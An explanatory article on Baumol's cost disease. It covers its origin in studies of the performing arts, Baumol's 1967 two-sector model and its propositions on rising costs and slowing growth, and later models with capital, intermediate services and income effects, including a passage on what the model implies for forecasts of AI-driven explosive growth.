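# Baumol's cost disease as a limit on economic growth

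## What the cost disease is and why it might limit growth

Baumol's cost disease is the tendency of some services to grow steadily more expensive relative to other things because nobody finds a way to provide them in fewer hours of work. It is named after the American economist William Baumol (1922–2017), who developed the idea in the 1960s with his Princeton colleague William Bowen. The usual example is live music. Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14, from 1826, lasts about 40 minutes, so a performance takes a little under 2.7 hours of work across the four players, the same as it did two centuries ago. In *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, the economists Helland and Tabarrok (2019) valued those hours at the average real wage of an American production worker, which was $1.14 an hour in 1826 and $26.44 in 2010. The labour in one performance cost $3.02 in 1826 and $70.33 in 2010, about 23 times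 as much.

Musicians' pay rose because pay rose in other jobs, and an orchestra that still offered the wages of 1826 would find no players. Rushton, in *B is for Baumol & Bowen*, describes a rough balance across the labour market. If a job takes long training and pays much less than the alternatives, people gradually leave it until the employer offers more. This adjustment can take years. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, accepted that pay in one activity may lag behind pay in another, but thought the gap could not widen indefinitely unless the lower-paid activity was dying out.

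Productivity here means output per hour of work, counted in physical units such as performances or cars. The progressive sector consists of activities in which productivity rises steadily, and the stagnant sector consists of those in which it rises slowly or not at all. Physical productivity does not measure the value of the output, which can rise even when the quantity produced per hour does not. Cochrane (2019) notes that an hour of quartet playing yields the same amount of music as before, but the music is now worth more, and musicians' pay reflects that value.

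### Origin in the performing arts

The idea came out of a study of the economics of the arts in the United States, commissioned by John D. Rockefeller III and August Heckscher, the director of a research foundation called the Twentieth Century Fund. In an account reproduced in VoxEU's *How William Baumol created cultural economics*, Baumol says he pleaded that he was too busy, then agreed on condition that the Fund also hire Bowen, then a young assistant professor. The two men gathered budget figures from performing companies. One night Baumol woke at four with the thought "I know why those costs are going up!" and made a few notes. About thirty years later, in the Symphony Orchestra Institute's interview *Symphony Orchestra Economics*, he recalled that Bowen's figures on orchestras were the first data to support his explanation.

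Baumol and Bowen published a short article in the *American Economic Review* in 1965 and a long book, *Performing Arts*, in 1966. Time magazine reported the book's finding that the performing arts outside Broadway had a deficit of about $25 million, which was growing by 6% to 8% a year. Critics of the companies blamed poor management, overstaffing by the unions or the fees of star performers. *Performing Arts* (Baumol and Bowen, 1966) argued that the underlying cause was the technology of live performance. Output per hour in the American economy had risen by about 2% a year for half a century. A car maker could therefore raise wages and recover some or all of the money through faster production, while an orchestra that gave the same raise had no productivity gain to offset it.

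Baumol used a symphony to make the same point in the orchestra interview. A half-hour work by Haydn for 30 musicians takes 15 hours of labour, as it did in the eighteenth century. He estimated that the labour needed to make a car falls by more than 3% a year, which halves it in a little over two decades. If pay in the two activities rises at the same rate, the concert must become more expensive relative to the car. An orchestra can lower its costs by economising, but they will then keep rising from the lower level. Rushton gives the example of a theatre that decides to stage only plays for one or two actors. Its wage bill falls that season, then rises again as the remaining actors' pay increases.

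The obvious objection is that a recorded performance can now reach millions of listeners. Baumol agreed in 1967 that the mass media had raised productivity spectacularly, but he classed their output as new products that compete with live performance. Helland and Tabarrok make the same distinction. A listener who chooses a recording over a concert has switched to a product of the progressive sector, and the concert still takes as many hours to produce. They add that people pay about $100 for a concert ticket when a recording of the same piece costs $10 or nothing, so for at least some listeners the two are not close substitutes. The objection is stronger against the claim that music lovers must suffer than against the claim about what concerts cost.

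### A two-product economy

A hypothetical economy makes only shirts and lessons, and has 100 hours of work to divide between them. One hour produces one shirt or one lesson. Everyone earns $10 an hour and pay is the only cost, so a shirt and a lesson each sell for $10. People buy 50 of each.

Now suppose productivity in shirt-making doubles, from one shirt an hour to two, while productivity in teaching stays the same. Shirt-makers' pay also doubles, from $10 to $20 an hour, and schools match it to keep their teachers. A shirt still costs $10 because it takes half an hour to make, but an hour-long lesson now costs $20. The relative price of a lesson, measured in shirts, has risen from one to two. The size of the pay rise doesn't affect this result. If wages had stayed at $10 an hour, a shirt would cost $5 and a lesson $10, so the relative price of a lesson would still be two shirts.

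The quantities bought depend on how readily buyers swap one product for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two quantities when their relative price changes by 1%. At σ = 0, people want one shirt with every lesson whatever the prices. If the price of lessons relative to shirts doubles, the number of shirts bought per lesson doubles at σ = 1 and quadruples at σ = 2.

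| | Shirts | Lessons | Lessons' share of spending, current prices | Lessons' share of output, original prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| After, σ = 0 | 67 | 67 | 67% | 50% |
| After, σ = 1 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 33% |
| After, σ = 2 | 133 | 33 | 33% | 20% |

When σ is below one, spending shifts towards the product that has become more expensive, and when σ is above one, it shifts away. Wages are equal and are the only cost, so lessons' share of the 100 hours equals their share of spending. At σ = 0, teaching's share of the workforce therefore rises from half to two-thirds.

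The last two columns show nominal and real shares. A sector's nominal share is its part of total spending at each year's prices. Its real share is its part of total output when every year's output is valued at the same fixed prices, here $10 for each product. At σ = 0, the nominal share of lessons rises from 50% to 67%, while the real share stays at 50%. The economy still produces one shirt for every lesson, so the rise in the spending share does not reflect a shift in production from goods to teaching.

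Two further elasticities describe the demand for a single product. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the product's price rises by 1% and incomes stay the same. The income elasticity is the percentage by which purchases rise when incomes rise by 1% and prices stay the same. In the example, the price of a lesson and the hourly wage have both doubled, so both elasticities affect the number of lessons bought. In the row for σ = 1, the higher price alone would have cut lessons from 50 to 25, but the higher income doubles them back to 50.

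The table uses an income elasticity of one for both products. If people's demand for teaching instead rises faster than their incomes, labour moves into teaching even without a low σ. Baumol thought that demand for higher education rose strongly with income and responded weakly to price, so families kept paying as fees rose. Hand-made pottery and glass had instead declined, surviving mainly as luxuries. The economist Alan Blinder describes both outcomes in VoxEU's *The remarkable intellectual achievements of William Baumol*. An activity with slow productivity growth either shrinks, as domestic service did, or takes ever more money, as education and health care have done.

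The example treats labour as the only input, but shirt-makers also use sewing machines. A workshop that doubles its output per hour by installing more machines has saved labour by using more capital. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. It rises when the workshop makes more shirts with the same hours and the same machines, for instance by finding a better way to cut the cloth. Baumol left capital out of his 1967 article to keep the mathematics simple, so output per hour and TFP are the same there, but they can differ a good deal in national accounts.

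### Rising costs and slowing growth

The relative price of a lesson is two shirts in every row of the table after the change. This rise in relative price is the cost disease proper. It occurs whatever buyers' tastes are, as long as productivity grows faster in one activity than in another and wages in the two move together.

It also doesn't make anyone in the example poorer. At σ = 0 people have 67 shirts and 67 lessons, up from 50 of each, and a lesson still costs one hour's pay. Helland and Tabarrok say string quartets have become costlier without becoming less affordable, so they prefer the term "Baumol effect" to "disease". Baumol came to a similar view. In an op-ed on rising education and healthcare costs, written after his 2012 book on the subject, he calculated that if American health costs kept rising at their recent rate, they would go from 15% of the average income in 2005 to 62%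 in 2105. He thought the country could bear this because rising productivity would let people buy more of everything else as well. That applies to society as a whole, but a household whose pay has fallen behind the average faces the higher price without the higher income. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* (2023) discusses this problem in connection with growing inequality.

Baumol also made a claim about growth, and it depends heavily on tastes. Suppose productivity in shirt-making keeps doubling while σ stays at zero. The economy's output of each product goes from 50 to 67, then to 80, then to 89. The first doubling raises total output by 33%, the second by 20% and the third by 11%. This slowing of the whole economy is the growth disease. It happens because shirt-making, though it improves as fast as ever, takes a shrinking share of spending (a half at the start, then a third, a fifth and a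 ninth), and an improvement adds to total output roughly in proportion to that share. Output can never pass 100 of each product, because 100 hours of work yield at most 100 lessons.

This result holds only under certain conditions, and Baumol derived it formally in 1967 for an economy that keeps the outputs of its two sectors in a fixed ratio. At σ = 1, by contrast, shirts would keep half of all spending however cheap they became, and each doubling would add as much to growth as the one before. An economy can therefore have the cost disease for centuries without the growth disease, and rising prices for tuition or concert tickets do not by themselves show that growth must slow.

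New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* recounts an extreme case that Baumol once used to argue for the arts, in which industry becomes so efficient that one week of work a year meets the whole demand for everything except art. The other 51 weeks are then free for music and theatre. This would be very good for orchestras but less good for growth, because any further progress in industry, however dramatic, could free only the one remaining week.

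### Explosive growth and forecasts about AI

World output has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades, which doubles it in a little over 23 years. Explosive growth means growth far above anything in the historical record. Economists commonly set the threshold at 30% a year, which doubles output in about two years and eight months. In some mathematical models, the term has the stronger meaning that output becomes infinite at a finite date.

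Some forecasters expect AI to bring explosive growth. They reason that once machines can do people's work, firms can build more machines instead of waiting for the workforce to grow. Baumol's argument applies when automation is partial, so that machines do some or most of the work but people are still needed for the rest. In the shirts and lessons example, shirts now stand for everything AI can do and lessons for everything it cannot. If AI made shirts free and unlimited, the economy with σ = 0 would move all its labour into teaching and end up with 100 lessons and 100 shirts. Output would double once and then stop growing, however much better the machines became. If σ were one or higher, output would have no such ceiling. A forecast of explosive growth under partial automation therefore depends on how much necessary work stays slow and how far an abundance of everything else can make up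 for it.

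## Baumol's 1967 model and what it proves

Baumol turned the argument into algebra in a twelve-page article in the *American Economic Review*, subtitled *The Anatomy of Urban Crisis*. The practical problem behind it was the finances of large American cities. Budgets that had been roughly adequate ten years earlier no longer covered the same services, and deficits persisted under mayors who had taken office promising to end waste and corruption. Baumol pointed out that cities spend most of their money on services such as schools, police and hospitals, which are hard to provide with fewer hours of work. He wanted to show that the costs of these services would rise even if nobody was at fault.

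### Two sectors and one wage

Sector 1 is stagnant and sector 2 is progressive. In the earlier example, lessons belong to sector 1 and shirts to sector 2. The outputs of the two sectors are

Y₁ = aL₁

Y₂ = bL₂e^(rt)

Here Y is the quantity produced, L is the labour employed and t is the number of years since the start. The constants a and b are the output of an hour's work in sectors 1 and 2 at the start. The term e^(rt) is what 1 grows to after t years of steady compound growth at the rate r. At r = 2% a year, it is about 1.2 after ten years, 2.7 after fifty and 7.4 after a hundred. Output per hour therefore stays the same in sector 1 and rises each year in sector 2.

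Both sectors pay the same wage, which rises as fast as productivity in sector 2:

W = W₀e^(rt)

The only assumption Baumol considered essential was that economic activities fall into these two types because of their technology and not through accidents of history. He called two others inessential. One is that labour is the only cost. The other is that money wages keep pace with productivity in sector 2, which affects the general level of prices but not the price of a lesson relative to a shirt.

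Baumol described the assumption that wages in the two sectors move together as "far more important". The assumption doesn't require equal pay. Baumol (1995), in *Health Care as a Handicraft Industry*, a lecture on medical costs, imagined car workers whose productivity and pay both rise by 4% a year while musicians' pay rises by only 2%. The labour cost of a car stays the same, while that of a concert still rises by 2% a year.

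### The four propositions

Proposition 1 is that the cost of a unit of output rises without limit in sector 1 and stays constant in sector 2. Unit cost is the wage bill divided by output. In sector 2, wages and productivity grow at the same rate, so unit cost stays at W₀/b. In sector 1, productivity is constant, so unit cost rises with wages and equals W₀e^(rt)/a. The ratio of sector 1's unit cost to sector 2's is therefore (b/a)e^(rt), whatever happens to money wages. At r = 2%, the ratio doubles about every 35 years.

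Proposition 2 brings in demand. Suppose that buyers always divide their spending between the two products in the same proportion, which is the case of σ = 1. Since wages are equal and are the only cost, labour also divides in a constant proportion, L₁/L₂ = A. The ratio of the outputs is then

Y₁/Y₂ = aA/(be^(rt))

and it falls towards zero. Baumol concluded that stagnant services tend to decline, and perhaps vanish, unless demand for them is highly inelastic, meaning that buyers hardly cut back when the price rises. His proof establishes less than that. With a constant workforce, the number of lessons stays the same at σ = 1, as in the earlier table, and falls only in comparison with shirts. For the number itself to dwindle to nothing, σ must be above one.

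Baumol's examples were of this second kind. Stately houses had become so costly to run that even the wealthy were giving them up. Theatres and fine restaurants kept raising their prices. He expected some of these activities to shrink to a luxury trade and others to be taken over by amateurs.

Proposition 3 concerns services that do not dwindle. Suppose that the ratio of the two outputs stays fixed, because the government subsidises the stagnant one, because buyers hardly respond to its price, or because they want much more of it as they grow richer. Baumol wrote the fixed ratio as

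K = (b/a)(Y₁/Y₂) = L₁/(L₂e^(rt))

At the start, when t = 0, K is simply the number of workers in sector 1 for each worker in sector 2. If L is the total workforce, it follows that

L₁ = LKe^(rt)/(1 + Ke^(rt))

L₂ = L/(1 + Ke^(rt))

As e^(rt) increases, L₁ approaches the whole workforce and L₂ approaches zero. With K = 1 and r = 2%, sector 1's share of workers rises from 50% to 73% after fifty years and 88% after a hundred. Baumol thought retailing was already on this path. Self-service and supermarkets had raised output per shop worker, but not continuously, and shops were employing a growing share of the labour force.

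Proposition 4 gives the effect on growth. Both outputs grow at the same rate, because their ratio is fixed, so total output grows at that rate too. Substituting L₂ into the equation for Y₂ gives

Y₂ = bLe^(rt)/(1 + Ke^(rt))

The top of this fraction grows at the rate r. The bottom grows at r multiplied by Ke^(rt)/(1 + Ke^(rt)), which is the share of the workforce in sector 1. Subtracting one from the other leaves the growth rate of the economy:

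growth = r/(1 + Ke^(rt))

This equals r multiplied by the share of the workforce still in sector 2, and it tends to zero along with that share.

The formula assumes a constant workforce. If the workforce grows at rate n, total output grows at n plus the expression above, and growth in output per worker falls toward zero. Baumol worded the proposition to allow for this. He also made it conditional, saying that an attempt to keep the two outputs in balance must lead to slower growth. He treated whether people would do so as a separate question, and said only that a shrinking share of workers in manufacturing might make it harder to maintain the growth rate.

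### How quickly growth slows

Baumol gave no numerical example of Proposition 4. The table below is calculated from his formula and two variants of it, with the workforce evenly divided at the start (K = 1). Growth rates are in per cent a year.

| Case | Now | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Highest possible total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output ratio, r = 2% | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.24 | Twice today's |
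| Fixed output ratio, r = 30% | 15 | 1.4 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | Twice today's |
| Constant spending shares (σ = 1), r = 2% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | No limit |
| Fixed output ratio, r = 2%, sector 1 improves by 0.5% | 1.25 | 1.19 | 0.98 | 0.77 | No limit |

At r = 2% the slowdown takes generations. Total output is 46% higher after fifty years and 76% higher after a hundred, and it never quite doubles, which is the same ceiling as in the shirts and lessons example. In general, the ceiling as a multiple of starting output is (1 + K)/K, or one divided by the stagnant sector's starting share of the workforce. An economy with a quarter of its workers in the stagnant sector could at most quadruple its output, while one with four-fifths in that sector could increase it by at most 25%.

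The ceiling does not depend on r, so faster progress in sector 2 brings the economy toward it sooner without raising it. If productivity in half of the economy grows 30% a year, total output at first grows 15% a year, well beyond anything in the historical record, but its growth falls to about 1.4% within ten years. By then 95% of the workforce is in sector 1 and total output is 90% above its starting level. Output in the model depends only on r multiplied by t, so ten years at 30% produce the same output as 150 years at 2%.

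### The assumptions behind the growth result

Proposition 1 holds under most changes to the model. Proposition 4 is less robust and depends on three assumptions that Baumol did not single out in his list of premises.

One assumption behind Baumol's result is that the ratio of the two outputs stays fixed. If spending shares stay constant instead, growth is 1% a year for ever, the average of 2% in one half of the economy and zero in the other. This calculation weights each sector by its current share of spending. Baumol's article used an index with fixed weights. With starting prices as the weights, growth would rise from 1% towards 2%, because the index would keep valuing the increasingly plentiful shirts at their old price. Growth does not slow by either measure. The choice of measure does not affect Baumol's own result, because both outputs grow at the same rate in it.

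The slowdown does not require a completely fixed ratio, however. At any σ between zero and one, spending and labour still drift towards sector 1 and growth weighted by spending still tends to zero, though it takes longer. At σ = 0.5, with the workforce evenly divided at the start, the ceiling is four times initial output, compared with twice under a fixed ratio. The slowdown depends on σ being below one, and the 1967 article does not establish that for the economy as a whole.

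The second assumption is that productivity in sector 1 does not grow at all. Nicholas Oulton, an economist at the Bank of England, restated the model with cars and haircuts. Oulton (1999), in *Must the growth rate decline?*, noted that if haircutting improves slowly, growth in the whole economy falls to that slow rate and not to zero. If g is the rate of improvement in sector 1, the formula becomes

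growth = g + (r − g)/(1 + Ke^((r − g)t))

With g = 0.5%, growth still slows, from 1.25% a year towards 0.5%. But total output reaches 2.7 times its starting level after a century, compared with less than 1.8 times in Baumol's case, and keeps rising without limit. Over long periods, a small amount of progress in the slow sector raises output more than a large acceleration in the fast one.

Baumol described his two types of activity as differing in degree. He wrote of activities that permit "only sporadic increases in productivity", and observed that a jet airliner raises the output of a professor who flies from New York to California to give a lecture. Setting productivity growth in sector 1 at exactly zero simplified the algebra, but without that assumption the growth rate stays above a positive minimum and total output can rise without limit.

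The third assumption is that consumers buy both products directly. Oulton showed that the conclusion about growth can reverse when the stagnant sector sells to other firms instead. Later theorists study this case together with the role of capital.

### Why some work might stay slow

The premise Baumol called essential concerns technology. In most manufacturing, he argued, labour is only a means to an end. Someone buying an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of work went into it, so the maker can reduce those hours year after year without the customer noticing. In some services, the labour is itself the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and critics and audience would object to any attempt to reduce it. Baumol thought teaching came close to this, because people judge a school partly by class size. He thought parents would worry about an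 elementary class of 50, and that even a college lecture to 2,000 students made people uneasy.

In the 1995 lecture, Baumol gave two reasons why productivity grows slowly in some industries. The first is that some work is hard to standardise. A factory can make thousands of identical cars, but a mechanic repairing a crashed car must first find out what is wrong with it, and a doctor must do the same with a new patient. The second is that quality is tied to personal attention. A doctor who hurries an examination, or a police force that spends less time on patrol, seems to be giving the public less. As evidence that these obstacles are deep, he said that the industries with slow productivity growth a century earlier were largely the same ones that lagged in 1995.

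The claim is strongest for the quintet, where fewer players would mean a different piece of music. It is weaker for teaching and medicine, where people value the hours mainly for their results. If pupils could learn as much with half the teacher's time, teaching productivity would double. Baumol allowed for this possibility in 1967, when he said that class sizes were limited unless there was a complete revolution in the approach to teaching. He did so again in 1995, when he wrote that quality depends on personal attention, or that people at least believe it does.

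The unit of output also matters. Baumol acknowledged that when a new treatment shortens hospital stays, the cost of curing the illness rises more slowly than the cost of a day in bed. In the foreword to Baumol's lecture, Adrian Towse of the Office of Health Economics, which hosted it, added that health care is a bundle of technologies, some of which may improve faster than the economy as a whole. The claim that services like health care stagnate is therefore a generalisation from experience, and a new technology can make it false for a particular activity.

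Making part of an activity more productive may not stop its total cost from rising, though. Television gave performers audiences of millions, yet Baumol reported that broadcasting costs were rising about as fast as those of live performance. The technical side of broadcasting had become so much more productive that it made up an ever smaller share of the budget. What remained was mostly the cost of the performers, so the total cost rose with it. This is Proposition 3 applied within a single industry.

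### Baumol's later reading

Baumol described the effect on growth differently over his career. In 1995 he said that growth in overall productivity "may well decline" as health care and education take a larger share of output. In a 2001 interview with the economist Alan Krueger, quoted in Hartwig and Krämer's *The Growth Disease at 50* (2017), he said that the more people work in slow-growing sectors that make final products, the slower average productivity will grow. He added that the opposite holds for slow sectors that supply other firms, which he had overlooked until Oulton pointed it out. In 2004 he told William Nordhaus that he had described a cost disease, not a growth disease. Nordhaus later published tests for both using American industry data.

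The last remark goes further than the other two, but it is consistent with the 1967 proofs, in which the slowdown depends on conditions that the rise in relative cost doesn't require. Proposition 4 is still valid wherever those conditions hold.

Baumol later argued that society can afford the rising costs, citing a point the economist David Bradford made in 1969. If productivity is rising in almost every sector and falling in none, people can have more of every product by moving some labour from the progressive sector into the stagnant one. The progressive sector can spare this labour because each remaining worker produces more. Baumol therefore called it an illusion that countries cannot pay for better health care and education.

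He illustrated this with American figures. If the trends in relative prices continued for fifty years from 1990, and if health care and education kept pace with the rest of output, health care would rise from 12% of national spending to more than 35%, and education from under 7% to nearly 30%. People would still consume far more of everything. Baumol put the increase at more than 3.5 times, but his assumed 2% annual growth yields only about 2.7 times over fifty years.

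He also held that 2% constant for simplicity, while conceding that it might fall. The 1967 formula gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose the two services start at 19% of spending and have no productivity growth, and the rest of the economy improves just fast enough for overall growth to begin at 2%. After fifty years, growth would be down to about 1.4%, and people would have about 2.3 times as much of everything as at the start. The growth disease would noticeably reduce the gain, but the country could still pay for its hospitals.

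Public services raise a further problem because the government must collect taxes to fund them. Andersen and Kreiner (2016) found that a welfare state remains sustainable under the assumptions behind the cost disease, and that it could be changed to benefit some people without harming anyone.

Baumol's optimism depends on continued progress. In a review posted by NYU Stern, his university's business school, a reviewer of his 2012 book objected that he had dismissed the possibility of a productivity slowdown too lightly. In a Policy Options article based on the book, Baumol wrote that if innovation stopped altogether, the cost disease would disappear, because no sector's productivity would be growing faster than the others', but poverty would become a much worse problem.

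The same article describes a handwritten note from the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson. She wrote that productivity was rising nearly everywhere, quickly or slowly, so almost everything took less human labour to produce than it used to, and that labour is the real cost of a product. Baumol wrote back to agree, but later said he had not grasped the full implications at the time.

Her point depends on productivity in the slow sector growing at least a little. In 1995 Baumol claimed that society could afford ever more of the stagnant services indefinitely, even if their productivity did not increase "one iota". In the 1967 model, with a constant workforce, the output of those services could then rise only by ever smaller amounts and never pass a fixed ceiling. The supply of health care or teaching can grow without limit only if productivity in the slow sector also rises, even if by just half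 a per cent a year.

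## When a stagnant sector does and does not cap growth in later theory

In the 1967 model, an activity is either progressive or stagnant and stays that way. Real activities usually mix inputs that improve quickly with inputs that hardly improve. A hospital uses scanners and nurses, and a computing department uses machines and programmers. Baumol studied such mixtures in the 1980s. Other economists later changed the model's assumptions about capital, who buys stagnant services, and how rising incomes affect demand. Output still has a ceiling in some of these versions but not in others.

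### Activities that become stagnant

Baumol, Blackman and Wolff (1985), in *Unbalanced Growth Revisited*, used the term "asymptotic stagnancy" for the pattern already seen in broadcasting costs. An activity that combines a progressive input and a stagnant input in fixed proportions becomes cheaper at first, but the stagnant input eventually accounts for nearly all its cost, which then rises like that of any other stagnant service.

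Suppose a computing job needs $80 of hardware and $20 of programmers' time. The price of the hardware halves every two and a half years. Programmers' pay rises by 2% a year, while their hourly output stays the same.

| | Now | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $80 | $5.00 | $0.31 | $0.02 |
| Programmers | $20 | $24.40 | $29.70 | $36.20 |
| Total cost | $100 | $29.40 | $30.00 | $36.20 |
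| Programmers' share | 20% | 83% | 99% | 99.9% |

The job becomes about 70% cheaper in ten years. Its cost reaches a minimum in the fourteenth year and then rises. By the thirtieth year it is rising almost as fast as wages. Hardware is still improving at its original pace, but there is almost no hardware cost left to save.

In *Information Technology and the Service Sector*, Baumol cited similar estimates that software and other labour-intensive work rose from perhaps 20% of computing budgets to about 80% during the 1970s. He warned that computing, which looked like the most progressive activity, could suffer from the cost disease.

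The gain from cheap hardware is permanent, however. After thirty years the job costs one-fifth as many hours of a programmer's pay as it did at the start. The effect also depends on using hardware and programming in fixed proportions. If users could easily replace programmers with hardware (σ above one), hardware would take a growing share of the budget and costs would keep falling. Programming must also remain stagnant. Baumol made his prediction conditional on the labour in such activities being nearly irreducible, and a new method of writing software could change that.

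He also suggested that the process might slow growth in the whole economy, because research is one of the labour-intensive information activities. Research raises productivity in manufacturing, which makes research more expensive relative to manufactured goods, so firms use less of it than they otherwise would. His example is a factory that could use computers to schedule production and so need fewer machines. If machines become cheap enough relative to computing, the firm buys more machines and schedules production the old way. Productivity growth then slows, the relative price of research rises more slowly, and firms use more research again. Growth could swing up and down as this repeats, or the obstacle to growth could get steadily larger.

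Baumol offered this as a possibility and did not estimate its size. As evidence, he showed that US total factor productivity growth fluctuated sharply from year to year between 1884 and 1969, but many other things could have caused that. Like lessons, research stays affordable as pay rises, so growth suffers only if firms respond to its higher relative price by doing less research.

### When firms buy the slow sector's output

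Oulton compared his economy of cars and haircuts with another in which people buy only cars. Car makers in the second economy combine their own workers with business services, such as accounting and consulting, which use only labour.

Let q₁ be productivity growth in the slow sector and r₁ the share of all workers employed there. Let q₂ be TFP growth in car-making, which is the yearly increase in the number of cars that firms can make from given amounts of all their inputs. In the economy with haircuts,

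growth = (1 − r₁)q₂ + r₁q₁

and in the economy with business services,

growth = q₂ + r₁q₁

If q₂ is 2% a year and q₁ is 0.5%, moving workers into the slow sector has opposite effects in the two economies.

| Share of workers in the slow sector | Growth if it sells haircuts to consumers | Growth if it sells services to car makers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 60% | 1.1% | 2.3% |

A worker who leaves a car plant to become a hairdresser no longer benefits from progress in car-making, but one who joins a consulting firm that serves the plant is still helping to make cars. When the plant finds a way to build more cars from the same inputs, it gets more out of the consultant's hours as well as its own workers' hours. Any improvement in consulting adds to this gain.

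Oulton therefore weighted each industry by the ratio of its total sales, including sales to other firms, to the economy's final output. These Domar weights, named after the economist Evsey Domar, add up to more than one, and in Britain in 1995 they totaled about 1.35.

Workers move into business services only if car makers want more of those services. Although business services become more expensive relative to cars, they become cheaper relative to labour, because an hour of work produces slightly more of them each year. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and services is above one, car makers respond by replacing their own staff with bought-in services, and growth rises towards 2.5%. If σ is below one, workers move the other way and growth falls towards 2%. Growth does not approach the slow sector's 0.5% in either case. This result requires productivity growth in business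 services (q₁) to be positive. If q₁ were negative, a larger share of workers in business services would reduce growth.

Oulton's result seems to contradict asymptotic stagnancy, which also concerns a slow input. The difference is that a slow input limits growth when the producers who use it cannot reduce the amount they need. In Oulton's model, better car-making reduces both the labour and the services needed for a car. If every car instead always required ten hours of consulting, and progress only reduced the hours worked on the assembly line, a car could never take fewer than ten hours of work unless consulting improved. Growth would then fall to the rate of improvement in consulting. Oulton considered progress biased towards labour and found that it qualified his result without reversing it, but he was assuming σ above one.

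Most industries sell to both firms and consumers, so both of Oulton's formulas apply in part. He estimated that TFP in Britain grew by 0.94% a year from 1973 to 1995, and that the growing weight of finance and business services contributed about 0.08 percentage points of that growth. The effect is small but positive, whereas Baumol's 1967 argument implies a loss.

Some of the shift may be relabelling. A factory that replaces its own cleaners with a contract firm moves workers into the service sector without changing how anyone cleans. Oulton answered that firms had been outsourcing work for decades, which suggested that they gained from it. He accepted that lower wages at the contractor could be part of the reason.

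### Capital goods and steady growth

Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, found that including capital, which Baumol left out in 1967, affects the conclusion about growth. Their model has any number of sectors that make consumer products, and a manufacturing sector that makes one consumer product and all the capital goods. All sectors combine capital and labour in the same way and differ only in TFP growth.

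In the model, workers move between consumer sectors as Baumol described. The ratio of employment in a slow sector to that in a fast one grows each year by (1 − σ) times the gap between their rates of TFP growth. With σ at 0.5 and a gap of two percentage points, the slow sector's workforce grows by 1% a year relative to the fast sector's. In the long run, almost everyone who makes consumer products works in the slowest sector. A sector with intermediate TFP growth first gains workers from faster sectors and later loses them to slower ones. Manufacturing employment has followed this pattern in many rich countries, and the model reproduces it if TFP growth in manufacturing lies between the rates in farming and services.

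Workers who make capital goods do not join this movement. Households in the model save a constant fraction of income, and firms spend it on capital goods however cheap these become. If the economy invests a quarter of its output, a quarter of its workers make capital goods, and the fraction stays the same while the other three-quarters drift into slow services. The capital-goods sector can therefore keep growing at a steady rate, which Ngai and Pissarides give as

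growth = γ/(1 − α)

Here γ is TFP growth in manufacturing and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If γ is 2% a year and α is one-third, the rate is 3% a year. It exceeds 2% because some of the extra capital goods are used to make more capital goods.

The steady 3% is the growth of output measured in units of capital goods, but consumption grows more slowly. Suppose consumers initially spend half their money on manufactured products and half on services with no TFP growth. Their consumption then grows by 2% a year. One percentage point comes from the average TFP growth of the things they buy, and the other from growth in capital per worker. As services take over consumer spending, the first part shrinks to zero and consumption growth slows to 1%. Baumol was right about the slowdown in this case, but consumption still doubles about every 70 years and grows without limit.

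This result holds only if capital can raise output per worker in the slow sector. Better equipment may let a hospital treat more patients with the same staff, but it will not let four musicians play more quartets in an hour. If the slowest service used only labour and its productivity never rose, Baumol's ceiling would return for any σ below one, even if factories kept producing more machines.

A bottleneck can also arise within investment. Ngai and Pissarides extended the model to several kinds of capital goods, such as machines and buildings. When σ between them is one, the economy's growth depends on a fixed-weight average of their TFP growth rates. When σ is below one, investment spending shifts towards the capital good that improves most slowly, and its TFP growth eventually determines the economy's growth rate. For example, slow progress in construction could hold back an economy with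 very fast progress in computers if firms needed a fixed amount of building space for each computer.

The return on saving, measured in what consumers buy, also falls as services take a larger share of spending. Someone who gives up a service today to buy a machine will later spend the machine's earnings on services that have become relatively more expensive. In the example above, the return falls by one percentage point. *The Rise of Services and Balanced Growth in Theory and Data* likewise derives a falling real interest rate from the shift to services, along with a rising rate of real investment, and notes that both agree with evidence across countries.

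### Demand that changes with income

In all these models, spending shifts because relative prices change. It also shifts as people get richer, towards luxuries (products with an income elasticity above one) and away from necessities like food. Coey (2025) points out that in an economy that makes houses and code, all the labour could end up in housing, all in coding, or split between the two, depending on what people want.

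Kongsamut, Rebelo and Xie modelled the effect of income with a Stone–Geary utility function. In its simplest form, people need a fixed minimum of a product such as food, and only what they consume beyond that minimum adds to their satisfaction. The minimum takes up much of a poor household's budget and very little of a rich one's. Their model produced steady growth for the whole economy while workers moved between sectors. But as Ngai and Pissarides objected, this result relies on assuming a particular relation between people's tastes and the available technology, which have no obvious reason to match.

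A fixed minimum matters less and less as incomes rise, so this kind of shift eventually fades. Later work by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri allows it to continue by describing demand so that each product's response to income persists at every level of income and is separate from σ. *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2022) draws on Timo Boppart's evidence that lasting income effects are an important part of structural change.

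If stagnant services are luxuries, lasting income effects can cause the growth disease even when σ is one or higher. People could spend nearly all their extra income on these services and bring growth almost to a stop. Duernecker and colleagues divided services into progressive and stagnant ones, and concluded from American data that the stagnant ones are luxuries but that the two groups are substitutes, with σ above one. In that case, stagnant services can come to dominate the economy only if their own productivity grows fast enough.

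A simplified calculation with only the two kinds of services shows why. Suppose productivity grows by 2% a year in progressive services and 0.5% in stagnant ones, σ is 1.5, and each 1% rise in income increases spending on stagnant services by 1% relative to spending on progressive ones. If stagnant services already dominated the economy, incomes would grow by only about 0.5% a year, which would raise relative spending on stagnant services by 0.5% a year. Their relative price would rise by 1.5% a year, which would reduce relative spending on them by 0.75% a year. The price effect is larger, so their share would fall and growth would recover.

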